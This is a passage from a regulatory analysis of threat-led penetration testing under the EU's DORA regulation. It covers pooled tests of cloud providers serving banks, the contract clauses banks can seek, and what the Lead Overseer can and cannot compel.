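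But outsiders still find serious flaws. Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2026* (2026) reports on a research programme that awarded $2.3 million. Working under Microsoft's testing rules, researchers found attack routes involving exposed credentials, access from one tenant to another, and chains of flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. Microsoft says the researchers demonstrated the possible impact without accessing customer data.

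That is fairly strong evidence that a large internal security staff misses flaws that outsiders can find. It is weaker evidence about what a TLPT would achieve, because the researchers were looking for technical flaws and had to stop before trying to reach a target unnoticed. Their work therefore doesn't show whether the provider's defenders would have caught a patient intruder, which the provider has an obvious interest in knowing. The provider's red team could be most useful as a guide, telling the outside testers where it has already looked and providing the leg-ups.

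### A provider's favourable account

Relations between providers and supervisors seem better than the papers from 2024 might suggest. At the March 2026 seminar, a speaker from a major cloud provider, whom Eurofi doesn't name, described the company's dealings with its overseers as constructive and praised their clear guidance. The company had introduced DORA contract terms in 2024 and found its designation as a critical provider "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Google Cloud also promised its Lead Overseer transparency and collaboration.

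The speaker asked for proportionate rules, consistent interpretation across Europe, and oversight that focuses on resilience outcomes without prescribing particular measures or methods. A provider could use the last request to argue against a compulsory 12-week attack, although a TLPT measures outcomes more directly than most audits do, because it tests whether the attackers can reach the flag and whether the defenders notice them. The speaker was discussing supervision in general, so the remarks don't show that the company would open its control plane to a pooled test.

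### Clauses to secure before signing

Banks have the most bargaining power before they move a critical system to the cloud, and they regain some at renewal. Article 30(4) requires both sides to consider standard clauses developed by public authorities. Such clauses would help smaller banks most. The clauses proposed below go beyond the minimum in Article 30 and are based on gaps in the law and in the providers' terms.

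| Clause | What it should settle | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | The provider joins individual and pooled TLPTs | The contract mentions only penetration tests of the customer's own deployments, or only pooled tests |
| Consent to pooling | The provider signs the pooled-test agreement within a fixed time if the legal conditions hold | The provider "may" agree, with no deadline or grounds for refusal |
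| Scope | Testers may attack the identity, key and administration systems behind the bank's services | The scope ends at the customer's account |
| Priority over testing rules | The test agreement overrides the provider's public rules | Tests must follow the provider's "current policies", which it can change |
| Secrecy | A few named employees of the provider know about the test | The bank has to use a general request form or support desk |
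| Testers | The designated firm approves the tester, and the fee doesn't depend on the findings | The provider chooses alone |
| Leg-ups | The provider supplies supervised access if testers get stuck | The contract excludes all access to internal systems |
| Stopping | Named people may stop the test for stated reasons and must agree on how to resume | The provider may interrupt at its discretion |
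| Findings and repairs | Participants learn the impact, the detection result and the repair date; authorities can read the full report; testers try the attack again after the repair | The bank receives only a certificate or summary |
| Frequency and cost | Any annual cap leaves each bank a place within its three-year cycle; fees have a ceiling | A daily rate without a limit, or a cap without a waiting list |
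| Subcontractors | A software supplier obtains the same cooperation from the cloud underneath it | Only the software supplier has a duty to cooperate |
| Refusal | An unjustified refusal counts as a significant breach and lets the bank leave | The contract provides no consequence |

A bank that can't get the provider to agree to everything should probably insist on agreement to pooling, the test's scope and the use of its findings. Without agreement on pooling and scope, the test may never reach the provider's layers, and without agreement on findings, the bank can't use what the testers learn there. It can leave naming the control team until much later.

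The bank should agree in advance on a rate for the provider's employees who work on the TLPT. According to CDW's copy of Microsoft's terms, Microsoft charges customers $4,000 a day for each employee who works on a customer audit, plus travel. The terms don't apply this rate to TLPTs, but if a provider did charge it, two employees working full time through the 12-week attack would cost $480,000 (2 × 60 working days × $4,000), not counting preparation or repairs.

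Article 28(7) requires banks to have termination rights for significant breaches, for proven weaknesses in a provider's management of technology risk, and where the contract prevents effective supervision. But leaving is expensive. Under the terms that CDW attached, a customer may end a Microsoft service without penalty when a regulator directs it to, but its existing spending commitments remain, and the parties must agree on other services to apply them to. The bank would also have to rebuild its payment system elsewhere. A provider knows this, so the threat to leave over a refused test is credible only if the bank has a tested exit plan, which Article 28(8) requires anyway for services that support critical functions.

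## Running a pooled test from notification to attestation

Suppose five banks run their payment systems on the same public cloud, and the provider has agreed to a pooled test. Four are large euro-area banks, so the ECB is their TLPT authority. The fifth is Swedish and has a Swedish authority. The banks must follow a procedure that the European Commission designed mainly for one bank at a time. A few provisions in the testing standards adapt it to pools by specifying who leads and who assesses which risks, but they leave nearly all the deadlines unchanged.

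Banks' lobbyists doubted that pooled tests would work. In March 2024, FIA, a trade association for the derivatives industry, asked authorities not to consider them until there was comprehensive TIBER-EU guidance. AFME's *DORA* (2024), a response on behalf of banks in the wholesale markets, called it "highly unlikely" that a pooled test could succeed or meet DORA's deadlines. Many paragraphs in the two responses are identical, so the opinions are not fully independent. The European supervisory authorities sent the Commission a revised draft of the standards in July 2024, and the Commission adopted the standards in February 2025 with pooled tests still in them.

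### The guidance that banks asked for

The ECB has since provided some guidance on pooled tests in its updated TIBER-EU handbook. The handbook is dated January 2025, though the *TIBER MT and DORA TLPT MT National Implementation Document* (2025) from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, gives its publication date as 11 February 2025. The ECB advises banks to keep the number of participants low and to all use the same testers and threat intelligence company, with one control team in the lead. The number of scenarios, the length of the attack and the testers' resources should be in proportion to the number of participants. The ECB calls this principle-based advice, which the parties should adapt to each test.

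The ECB's November 2025 guide for large banks has one sentence on pooling, which reserves it for exceptional cases. Its explanation of how the ECB sorts upcoming tests mentions only individual and joint ones. The TIBER-EU handbook refers to about a dozen further guidance documents, on topics from the control team to the attestation, and none of their titles mentions pools. So the banks have principles but not the operating manual they wanted. A model agreement and a model repair plan would probably help them most.

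### About 60 weeks, before approvals

| Step | Weeks | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope document, counted from the notification | 26 | Maximum (six months) |
| Threat intelligence | 4 | Typical |
| Attack | 12 | Minimum |
| Attack reports and joint review by testers and defenders | 10 | Maximum |
| Summary report and repair plan | 8 | Maximum, counted from the authority's notice that the attack reports are complete |
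| **Total** | **60** | **Before approvals** |

The 60-week total leaves out the testers' attack plan, for which the ECB suggests two to three weeks. It also leaves out the time authorities take to approve documents, because the Commission sets no deadlines for approval. Suppose the plan takes three weeks and the authority needs two weeks for each of five approvals (the scope, the intelligence report, the attack plan, the attack reports and the summary). The test then takes 73 weeks (60 + 3 + 5 × 2). If the attack lasts 20 weeks because there are five banks, the test takes 81 weeks, more than half of the three-year cycle.

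AFME asked for adjusted timing for pooled tests and for their results to count for at least five years. The Commission granted neither request, though the attack must be proportionate to the number of firms and providers involved. The ECB says it may change how often a bank has to test, so a pool of large banks could ask for a longer interval but can't count on getting one.

The banks have more control over when they start, because the ECB allows them to begin looking for testers before the formal notification. A pool that waits for the notification would have to negotiate its agreement, hire two companies and define the scope within the same six months.

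### Choosing the bank that leads

Under the adopted rules, a pooled test starts when one bank tells its authority that it wants to pool. AFME had assumed that the provider would choose the participants, and asked whether a bank that had recently tested the same systems could refuse to take part. A bank that doesn't want to join can presumably decline to sign the agreement.

The banks' authorities pick the designated entity, and that bank's authority leads the test unless they agree otherwise. If one of the four euro-area banks is designated, the ECB would normally lead. The other authorities may observe or assign a test manager, but the lead authority makes the decisions. This largely answers FIA's concern that several authorities would each consider the same request while the testers waited.

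The bank whose staff know most about the provider's identity and key systems is a better choice for the designated bank than the largest one, because its staff will have to challenge the testers. If the provider's employees start drafting the designated bank's documents, the bank probably doesn't have the people it needs.

AFME feared that the role would put "undue liability" on the designated bank. The Commission kept that bank responsible for giving the lead authority the documents and monitoring the test, but explained that the other banks' obligations remain unaffected. This clarifies each bank's duties towards the authorities, but not who compensates whom if the designated bank makes a mistake and the other four lose a year, so the banks need a clause on this in their agreement.

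The five banks should also ask the authorities to send their notification letters on the same day, preferably after everyone has signed the agreement. Each bank has three months from its letter to submit a project plan, the name of its control team lead and a code name, and six months to submit the scope document, so letters sent on different dates would give the banks different deadlines.

### One agreement instead of 28

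Five banks, the provider, the tester and the threat intelligence company make eight parties, and all eight can sign a single confidentiality agreement. The ECB recommends something similar, asking the participants for a mutual agreement with the testers and the intelligence company on matters such as confidentiality, forbidden actions and the protection of the parties. FIA predicted a "web of legal agreements" because every participating firm would need non-disclosure agreements with the others. If all eight parties signed separate agreements in pairs, they would need 28 (8 × 7 / 2), and a sixth bank would add eight more.

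A single agreement is easier to manage but can still be hard to negotiate, because one reluctant party holds up the other seven. If the provider's lawyers are still rewriting the liability clause when the project plans are due, the scope documents will probably be late as well. The banks should set a deadline for signing, after which they go back to individual tests.

The agreement also has to cover insurance. AFME asked how the testers' indemnity insurance would work with several banks. The insurance rules in the standards don't mention pools. The safest approach is to have the insurer confirm in writing that all five banks and the provider can claim, and that the limit is high enough for an outage affecting all of them at once.

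### Keeping the control team small

FIA and AFME both warned that every firm would expect a seat on the control team, which would make it too large for quick decisions. With three people from each of the eight parties, the team would have 24 members. The adopted standards instead imply that each bank has its own control team and that the designated bank's team also handles the risks of testing together. The ECB suggests that the control teams agree among themselves before they meet the authority and the companies they have hired.

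In the example, a common group of seven should be enough, with one person from each bank and two from the provider. It would decide only matters concerning the shared systems. The group is too large if members start bringing deputies, or if the testers regularly have to wait until the next weekly meeting for an answer to a request.

The provider needs those two seats. AFME reported an "emerging understanding" among its members that supplier staff could belong to the control team and the blue team only if the supplier was part of the bank's own group. The Commission's definitions have no such limit. One of the provider's two representatives should be senior enough in its incident response to be told immediately when its defenders notice something.

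Even with small control teams, many people will know about the test, because each bank's management body must approve its scope document. With four people on each control team and ten on each management body, 70 people at the five banks would know before the attack begins (5 × 14). Leaving the start date out of the scope documents and using code names for the other banks can reduce the risk of a leak.

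### Scope and risks

The ECB's rule of thumb is that one bank should include at most ten critical functions in a test. Five banks could therefore bring 50, and the intelligence company's proposed scenarios have to cover all of them. FIA and AFME both argued that depth matters more than breadth, and they are surely right about pooled tests. Each of the five banks should include only its payments function and the systems behind it. If a bank wants to add its trading platform because the testers are already there, it should test the platform separately.

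In its scope document, each bank must still list all its critical functions and explain why it left any out of the test. FIA wanted to delete this requirement because the explanations would be repetitive, but the Commission kept it. Competitors could learn a lot about a bank's business and suppliers from such a list, so the banks should submit their scope documents separately.

Each control team has to assess the risks to its own bank and help the designated bank's team find joint risks. The ECB's example is a single point of failure at the provider. If all five banks sign in through the same identity service, one mistake by the testers could stop payments at all of them at once.

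AFME objected that a bank can't assess risks inside another company's systems. The adopted rules assign this work but don't give the banks the provider's technical knowledge. The provider could solve much of this problem by writing one description of the shared systems for all five banks, covering what depends on those systems, how they fail and how long they take to recover. The banks are guessing if their assessment lists "provider outage" as a risk but doesn't name a system or a recovery time.

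The Commission also requires banks to consider damage that the defenders cause, including damage to third parties. In a shared cloud, this risk could be greater than the risk from the testers. The provider's defenders believe the attack is real, so if they find an intruder in the control plane, they may revoke thousands of credentials or cut off part of the network. A hospital could then lose access to its systems even though the testers did nothing to it. The provider's representatives need to know which emergency measures would affect other tenants and how to delay those measures without explaining why.

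### Threat intelligence and scenarios

The intelligence company has to study five banks and a cloud provider. If it divided the typical four weeks equally, it would have just over three working days for each. The ECB's range of four to six weeks is a better guide for a pool, though even six weeks is tight. The company can save time by describing the likely attackers once for all five banks, because criminals who want to insert false payments probably have similar reasons to attack each of them.

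FIA found it unclear whether the company gathering the intelligence also had to look for exposed passwords, vulnerable software and similar openings at the provider. The adopted standards still describe this as a search for information about the bank. The ECB's handbook is clearer that if a test includes outsourced infrastructure and the provider that runs it, the intelligence report also covers that provider.

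Each bank's control team lead then selects at least three scenarios, and at least one scenario in the pool must include the provider's underlying systems. The Commission doesn't specify whether all five banks may count the same provider scenario towards their three. If they share one scenario and each add two, the pool has 11 (1 + 5 × 2). If the lead authority lets them share two and each add one, the pool has seven (2 + 5). The banks need a decision before the intelligence company writes the scenarios in full.

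A first pool would probably work better with seven banks. The two shared scenarios could be the theft of a provider administrator's credentials and an escape from one tenant into the control plane. Each bank would then add an attack on its own staff and settings.

A scenario meant to test the provider can easily end up testing a bank instead. For example, the testers might steal a bank engineer's password, log in to the cloud as any customer would, and count this as testing the provider. An attack plan has this problem if every flag is in a bank's account and no step requires help from the provider.

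The intelligence report must contain at least one scenario in which an attacker makes a service unavailable, one in which they alter data and one in which they obtain confidential information. The unavailability scenario is the most dangerous on a shared cloud. The testers could carry it out on a single bank's backup system, or stop once they have the permissions needed to shut down the shared service.

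### Testers and their time

The standards require a team of external testers to have a manager and at least two other members. Three people working for 12 weeks provide 36 person-weeks. Split equally among five banks and a provider, that is six person-weeks each, including management and the weekly reports. Nine people would provide 108 person-weeks, or 18 each.

AFME proposed tying the 12-week minimum to a number of full-time staff, so that a bank could shorten the attack by paying for more testers. The Commission was right to keep the fixed minimum, because testers are meant to imitate patient attackers. But AFME's idea of counting staff time is useful for a pooled test, whose agreement should set a minimum number of person-weeks as well as a minimum duration. Otherwise, a 20-week attack by three people could pass for a thorough test.

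AFME and FIA also doubted that anyone on the market had enough experience of pooled tests, and feared that every bank would want a veto over the choice of testers. The standards require at least five references from penetration tests and red-team exercises, but no experience of pooled tests. If no suitable company is available, banks may in exceptional circumstances hire one that does not meet the standards, provided they take measures against the added risk. The agreement could limit vetoes to conflicts of interest and failures to meet the legal requirements, and set a deadline for them of, say, ten working days.

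If the testers get stuck in the provider's systems, only the provider can give them a leg-up, such as an administrator's account for the control plane. The attack plan must include deadlines for leg-ups. Under the ECB's rules, the provider may not hand over the flag itself or switch off security controls as a leg-up. A provider that wants to avoid embarrassment could delay its help. One missed deadline may be an accident, but after two the designated bank should involve the test managers, because the provider's systems go untested while the testers wait.

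A leg-up can also give the testers too much access. An account on a shared identity system may let them reach all five banks when the plan needed access to only one. The provider should restrict each account to a single purpose and set it to expire.

### When defenders discover the test

A pooled test can be discovered in more ways than an individual one. AFME describes one of these ways, based on its members' experience. Testers often rent ordinary cloud services to send their deceptive emails, and register the work with the cloud company so that it doesn't close their accounts. When the bank's defenders report the abuse and the company does nothing, they conclude that they are watching an authorised test.

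In the example, the five banks' defenders might send abuse complaints to the provider under test. If the provider ignored them, the banks' defenders would become suspicious, and if it investigated them, its own defenders might see that the attacks were connected. The testers should therefore rent their equipment from a different cloud company, and the provider's representatives should see all abuse complaints from the five banks.

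Defenders at different banks also exchange warnings. The ECB tells control teams to contain any reports that defenders make to the police, incident response teams and information-sharing platforms. In a pool, an alert from one bank could prepare the defenders at the other four. If the address of a tester's server appears in an industry alert, the testers have to replace their equipment that day.

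If someone discovers the test, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test managers must approve it. FIA and AFME wanted control teams to decide alone, since a few hours' delay can be enough to expose a test. The draft they quoted required the control team to submit its proposal to the authority itself. The Commission kept the approval requirement but gave the decision to the authority's test managers, which should be faster. A pool can save more time by putting standard responses in the attack plan, so that a test manager only has to confirm one over the phone.

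As a last resort, testers and defenders can continue the attack in the open for a limited time, which counts towards the 12 weeks. The ECB wants this open phase limited to one scenario if possible. The provider's defenders could then work openly with the testers on the control plane while those at the five banks remain unaware. This is a good reason to keep the scenarios as independent as possible.

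If a test stops being secret, the test manager may conclude that it doesn't meet the conditions for an attestation, according to the ECB's guide for large banks. One careless engineer at the provider could therefore waste a year's work at five banks. The standards don't settle whether a leak at one bank also invalidates the test for the other four, so the banks should ask the lead authority before they begin.

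### Stopping the attack and cleaning up

The Commission allows a control team lead to suspend a test in exceptional circumstances, for example if it threatens data or could disrupt the provider's services. The wording is wide enough to cover harm to a hospital on the same cloud. But a pool has five control team leads, and the standards don't specify whether any one of them can stop the whole test. A sensible rule would let each bank stop work on its own systems, and let any bank or the provider stop work on shared systems. The designated bank and the lead authority could then decide when to resume.

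The ECB's documents differ slightly on how freely a control team can stop a test. The handbook lets the team halt a test at any time, while the guide for large banks describes a pause ordered in agreement with the test manager. On a shared cloud, the control team should be able to stop first and call the test manager afterwards.

Only the provider can see early signs of harm to other tenants, such as more failed logins or slower starts for new virtual machines. So it should report a few of these measures to the common group every day while the testers are working on shared systems. The ECB already recommends daily meetings in critical phases.

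Cleaning up is more urgent after a pooled test than after a test of one bank. The ECB would ideally have the testers' traces left in place until the testers and defenders have reviewed the attack, which can be ten weeks after it ends. A hidden access point may be an acceptable risk for that long in a bank's own server, but not in a control plane that serves thousands of customers outside the test. The testers should immediately remove their tools from the shared systems, and the provider should immediately replace the stolen credentials, even if the review then has to rely on recordings and logs. The provider should also check its backups, since restoring an old copy could bring back the testers' software.

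### Reports and review

The testers have four weeks after the attack to write their report. The defenders' report and two joint exercises must follow within ten weeks of the attack. In the first exercise, the replay, testers and defenders go through the attack step by step. In the second, called purple teaming, they work together on weaknesses they found and on attacks that the testers couldn't try.

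FIA argued that compulsory purple teaming "does not make practical sense" in a pool, since it would bring together several banks' defenders and the provider's. The Commission kept it, but the standards don't require everybody to be in the same room. The provider and all five banks could attend one session on the shared systems, and each bank could hold another on its own part. The testers would have to attend all six sessions in the six weeks after they deliver their report, which is hard but possible if the banks book the dates before the attack ends.

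The defenders' report is a weaker point. It must state what the defenders detected at each step of the attack and include the matching log entries, but the banks don't have the provider's control-plane logs. If the provider writes one section about the shared systems, all five banks can attach it to their reports. That section is worth very little if it claims the provider's staff detected the testers but includes no log entries. The provider must also start preserving the relevant logs on the first day of the attack, because otherwise it may routinely delete them before anyone asks for them.

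### Findings that no bank can fix

The lead authority checks that the reports are complete. Within eight weeks of the authority's notice, each bank must submit a summary and a remediation plan, which describes how it will fix the weaknesses. AFME had asked that banks submit the two together, and the adopted standards give them the same deadline.

AFME and FIA also asked whether a pool would write one plan or several, and whether the designated bank could be liable for the provider's repairs. Each participant follows every step unless the lead authority decides otherwise, so by default the five banks write five plans. The standards don't make the designated bank responsible for repairs at the provider. But for every finding, a plan must explain the underlying cause and name the bank's own employees or departments responsible for the repair. If the testers entered the control plane through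 an old administrator account, none of the five banks could close that account or find out on its own why it was still open.

The banks could handle such a finding in two parts. The provider explains the cause and gives a repair date in an annex common to all five plans. Each bank then adds what it will do in the meantime, and names an employee responsible for those measures and for pressing the provider. It might encrypt payment records with keys that the provider doesn't hold, or require a second approval outside the cloud for large payments. These temporary measures matter because FIA and AFME both say that technical repairs can take more than a year.

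An entry such as "provider to advise" with no date means the pool has found a weakness but has no plan to fix it. The designated bank should ask for the provider's draft annex soon after the testers' report arrives, while there is still time to involve the provider's management.

### The attestation

When several authorities have taken part, the lead authority issues the attestation to the tested banks. The Commission requires the attestation to state the dates of the test, the length of the attack, the functions in scope and any of those that the testers didn't test. The attestation also names the other banks and the provider, where relevant, and lists the documents the authority examined.

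The attestation doesn't have to include which flags the testers reached or whether the defenders noticed them. A bank could therefore receive its attestation even if the testers took over the provider's control plane in the first week. Anyone who wants to know how the provider performed needs the summary report, which lists the flags, the detections and the help the testers received.

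## What supervisors can require of a critical provider

The authority that monitors a pooled test can press the participating banks to reduce a risk, but it can't order their cloud provider to close, say, an old administrator account that let the testers in. DORA therefore adds direct oversight of the technology companies that European finance depends on most. This work is shared by three European supervisory authorities, the European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. They designate the critical providers, and one of the three becomes the Lead Overseer of each. A Lead Overseer has strong powers to investigate how a provider protects itself, but much weaker powers to make it change anything.

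### How a provider becomes critical

The process starts with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the three authorities collected these registers, assessed the providers together with national supervisors, and gave the companies they considered critical a chance to respond. Article 31 of the European Union's regulation sets four criteria, and the authorities must take all of them into account:

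- how badly a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms it serves;
- how important those firms are, including how many of them count as systemically important;
- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, directly or through a subcontractor;
- how hard it would be to replace the provider.

A supplier with thousands of small customers that could all switch within a month is therefore unlikely to qualify. A cloud that few banks rent directly could still qualify if most banks use software that runs on it. If the provider belongs to a group, the authorities consider the whole group's services.

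Some companies can't become critical providers, including those that mainly serve their own financial group and those that serve only local financial firms in one EU country. A banking group's own data centre company is therefore exempt, however much the group depends on it.

A provider has six weeks to respond to the assessment, and oversight begins no later than a month after the final notification. The Lead Overseer depends on which type of financial firm holds the largest share of the customers' total assets. If banks do, the EBA oversees the provider.

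On 18 November 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. It also includes two data centre operators (Equinix and InterXion), three telecoms companies (Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange), and five consulting and technology service companies (Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services). The other four are Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business, which supply financial data or software, and SAP, which sells business software. The authorities must update the list every year. A company that isn't on it can apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months.

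### What an overseer can find out

Each provider has a joint examination team, with members from the three authorities and from the supervisors of the provider's financial customers. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) explains that the three have also put their own overseers into one joint directorate. Every year the overseers assess the risks at each provider and send it a draft plan of the main examinations. The provider then has 15 days to comment on how the plan would affect customers outside DORA, such as a hospital on the same cloud.

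The Lead Overseer's mildest tool is a simple request for information, which the provider may decline to answer. If the overseer makes the same request by formal decision, the provider must answer or face a penalty. The overseer can demand contracts, internal policies, security audit reports, incident reports and anything else it needs for its work, which presumably includes the findings of the provider's own red team. A bank usually sees only a summary of this material.

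In a general investigation, the examiners can also examine and copy records and data, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. They can interview other people who consent. In an inspection, they can enter the provider's premises and seal rooms or records. They normally have to give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or when notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection.

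Supervisors could use these powers to answer questions that a pooled test leaves open. If testers had used a forgotten administrator account, for example, examiners could ask for a list of all such accounts, find out why nobody had closed them, and check the logs for signs of a real intruder. The list would cover accounts the testers hadn't tried, since 12 weeks is only enough time to try a few routes. But examiners would learn little about whether the provider's defenders would notice an unannounced attack.

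### Headquarters outside the EU

The people who run a US cloud's identity and key systems may well work in the United States. Article 36 allows inspections there only if the Lead Overseer can't reach its objectives through the provider's EU subsidiary or premises. The inspection must also be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms, the provider must consent, and the foreign authority must not object.

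Even with consent, the examiners have fewer powers abroad. They can enter premises, read and copy records, and interview people who agree to it. They can't summon representatives, request traffic records or seal rooms there. If the inspection can't go ahead, the overseer has to work from the facts and documents it has, explain the consequences of not inspecting, and take them into account in its recommendations. A provider can still refuse entry, but it might receive tougher recommendations as a result.

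*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the designations give regulators over cloud providers. ESMA's list names the EU subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, while for IBM, Kyndryl and Bloomberg it names the parent company. A subsidiary that sells cloud contracts in Europe may not hold the control-plane logs or employ the engineers who understand them, and would then need its parent's help to answer a demanding request.

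Naming the parent would not solve the main problem, because the consent rule in Article 36 applies to every critical provider. DORA also expects non-EU providers to have a European subsidiary. If a provider doesn't set one up within 12 months of its designation, financial firms may no longer use it. The legislators wanted a company within reach of European courts, mainly so that penalties would be enforceable.

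The choice of company could matter more for the size of those penalties. Article 35(8) bases them on the worldwide turnover "of the critical ICT third-party service provider". DORA expressly takes the whole group into account for designation, but Article 35(8) has no such rule. A provider could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts, and it might win.

### Which failures can lead to a penalty

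| What the Lead Overseer does | What the provider must do | Penalty for refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a simple request for information | Nothing, but a voluntary answer must not mislead | No |
| Demands information by decision | Answer completely and on time | Yes |
| Opens a general investigation by decision | Supply records and explanations | Yes |
| Orders an inspection in the EU | Let the examiners in | Yes |
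| Proposes an inspection outside the EU | Decide whether to consent | Apparently not, since consent is a condition |
| Issues a recommendation | Announce that it will follow it, or explain why not | No |
| Requests a report on what the provider did about a recommendation | Deliver the report | Yes |

Article 35(6) allows penalties for failures under points (a), (b) and (c) of the overseer's powers, which cover information, examinations and follow-up reports. It does not cover recommendations, which are in point (d), so a provider can ignore one without paying a penalty. The provider must still deliver the follow-up report, but a truthful report that it has done nothing would seem to satisfy that duty.

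Where penalties do apply, the Lead Overseer must impose them if the provider still hasn't complied after a period of at least 30 days. They can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The maximum is about 1.8 days of turnover (1% × 182 days), or 0.5% of annual turnover, which is about €500 million for a provider with an annual turnover of €100 billion. This is a serious sum for withholding a document, though a company that badly wanted to hide something could afford it. The overseer must normally publish each penalty, and the publicity may worry the provider more than the payment.

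### Can an overseer order a threat-led test?

An overseer can examine how a critical provider tests its own systems and recommend a better test, but it can't order a TLPT or run one itself. Article 33(3)(g) lists "the testing of ICT systems, infrastructure and controls" among the subjects the overseer must assess, and Article 35(1)(d) lets it "issue recommendations" on all of those subjects. The articles on investigations and inspections don't add a power to attack the provider's systems.

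An overseer could try to read a power to order penetration testing into Article 39. The article allows "all necessary onsite inspections", which must cover the full range of systems, networks and devices used for financial services. Inspecting a network might include having testers try to break into it.

This reading is hard to defend. The only on-site powers Article 39 specifies are entering and sealing. When legislators provided for attacks on live systems in Article 26, they added rules on testers, insurance, risk management and, for pooled tests, the provider's written agreement. It would be odd if an overseer could carry out such attacks without any of these rules, especially as it must also try to minimise disruption for customers outside DORA. The European Supervisory Authorities' guide, which has no legal force, describes four kinds of examination (regular monitoring, information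 requests, investigations and inspections) and doesn't include tests. A provider ordered to undergo a test could ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the order.

Inspectors could probably still ask an engineer to show that a cancelled credential no longer works. That would check one control, with everybody watching.

Under Article 49, the authorities can also develop crisis exercises based on cyber-attack scenarios to improve communication and coordination in a major incident. A bank, its supervisor and a cloud provider could use one to practise responding to the loss of the control plane, but the exercise wouldn't show whether an attacker could take over the control plane.

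A recommendation can still be specific. An overseer could recommend that a provider hire outside testers to covertly attack its control plane, with the flags in dummy tenants. It could also recommend changes to the provider's contracts, because Article 35(1)(d)(ii) covers terms of service that help prevent single points of failure or limit damage to the financial system. A standard clause consenting to pooled tests seems to qualify. If a large provider accepted the clause, all its financial customers could benefit, including small banks that could not have negotiated it themselves.

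### A refusal, step by step

Suppose five banks ask a designated US cloud provider for a pooled test and it declines, saying an attack on its control plane could harm hospitals. The banks' contracts mention only tests of their own accounts. The provider hasn't breached any order, because a pooled test needs its agreement. What happens next depends on whether supervisors think the refusal leaves a serious risk.

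1. **The banks report the refusal.** They tell the ECB, which passes it on to the Lead Overseer, since the two must exchange relevant information about critical providers. The ECB shouldn't start its own campaign against the provider. Once the yearly oversight plan is in place, supervisors may take measures concerning a critical provider only in agreement with the Lead Overseer.
2. **The overseer asks for evidence.** It demands, by decision, the provider's red-team reports and penetration tests for the past three years. Allow 30 days for the answer. If the provider refuses, a daily penalty follows.
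3. **The joint examination team investigates.** It compares the reports with the provider's records and finds that no outsider has ever attacked the control plane without the defenders' knowledge. Allow three months.
4. **The overseer recommends a test.** It has three months after the investigation to adopt its recommendations. Before that, it must consult the Oversight Forum, a committee of European and national supervisors, and give the provider 30 days to submit evidence of the likely effect on customers outside DORA. The provider repeats its argument about hospitals, and now has to support it with facts.
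5. **The provider answers.** Within 60 days it must either announce that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. It refuses again, and no penalty follows.
6. **The overseer names the provider.** If it finds the explanation insufficient, it must publish the provider's name and the nature of the problem, unless publication would cause disproportionate damage or seriously endanger markets.
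7. **The banks have to respond.** Their supervisors tell them about the risk, and the banks must take it into account, for example with the temporary safeguards they would use against a weakness that the provider hasn't repaired.
8. **The supervisors consider the last resort.** If a bank does too little, its supervisor can warn it that a decision may follow within 60 days. The supervisor can then require the bank to suspend its use of the service, partly or completely, until the provider has dealt with the risk. If necessary, it can require the bank to end the contract.

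With the two periods assumed above, these steps take up to 11 months (30 + 90 + 90 + 60 + 60 days), not counting any time the bank is then given to move its systems. The banks' scope documents are due long before that, so the banks should go ahead with individual tests and a simulated break-in.

The order in step 8 goes to the banks, so the provider loses customers but never has to accept the test. The threat of such an order is also least believable against the largest clouds. Before ordering a bank to leave, its supervisor must consider whether leaving would endanger the bank's operations, and must give it enough time to carry out its exit plan. If dozens of banks ran their payments on the same cloud, a sudden order to leave might do more harm than the weakness that prompted it.

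A partial suspension is more plausible. Article 42(6) covers the "use or deployment" of a service, so a supervisor could perhaps stop banks from deploying a new payment service on the cloud while letting them keep their existing systems there. The provider would lose new business, but payments through the existing systems would continue.

The recommendation may work without any of this. Several supervisors would have examined the provider's reasons by then, and its competitors could advertise that they accept pooled tests. The provider would also find it much harder to give the same vague answer to an overseer that has the red-team reports than to five banks that have never seen them. It might offer a narrower test, limited to dummy tenants and a few administration systems. That would be a good result for most banks, and they should probably accept it.

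### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has its own regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury decides which companies are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority make and enforce the rules for them. A designated company must use scenario tests to check whether it could keep providing its most important services through a severe but plausible disruption, and must rehearse its response to incidents. Neither duty requires it to send covert attackers into its live systems, so scenario testing is not a substitute for a TLPT.

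Unlike a Lead Overseer, the British regulators can direct a designated company to take a particular action or refrain from it. On its face, that power looks broad enough to cover a test, though a regulator would still have to justify the risk to other customers. At step 4 of the refusal above, British regulators could at least consider an order, whereas the Lead Overseer can only make a recommendation.

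The two systems will often oversee the same cloud providers. In January 2026, the European authorities signed a memorandum with the three British ones to cooperate in overseeing critical providers, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Jointly examining a cloud provider's testing programme would be a sensible early use of the memorandum, since the provider's identity systems may well serve customers in both Britain and the EU.

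### The first year of oversight

According to a contribution to Eurofi's March 2026 seminar papers, the European framework has been fully operational since January 2026, covers all 19 providers and has a team of ECB staff contributing to it. The ECB was also using on-site inspections to check how banks manage their technology suppliers. Combining oversight of providers with inspections of banks makes sense, because an overseer's recommendation has little force if the banks that rely on the provider don't act on it.

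By the end of the year, the supervisors were under pressure to move faster. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that authorities heard calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies. Patching, the installation of security updates, is one of the few measures that Article 35 explicitly names as a subject for recommendations. An overseer could demand a provider's patching records within weeks and fine it for withholding them, but not for patching slowly.

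### AI developers as critical providers

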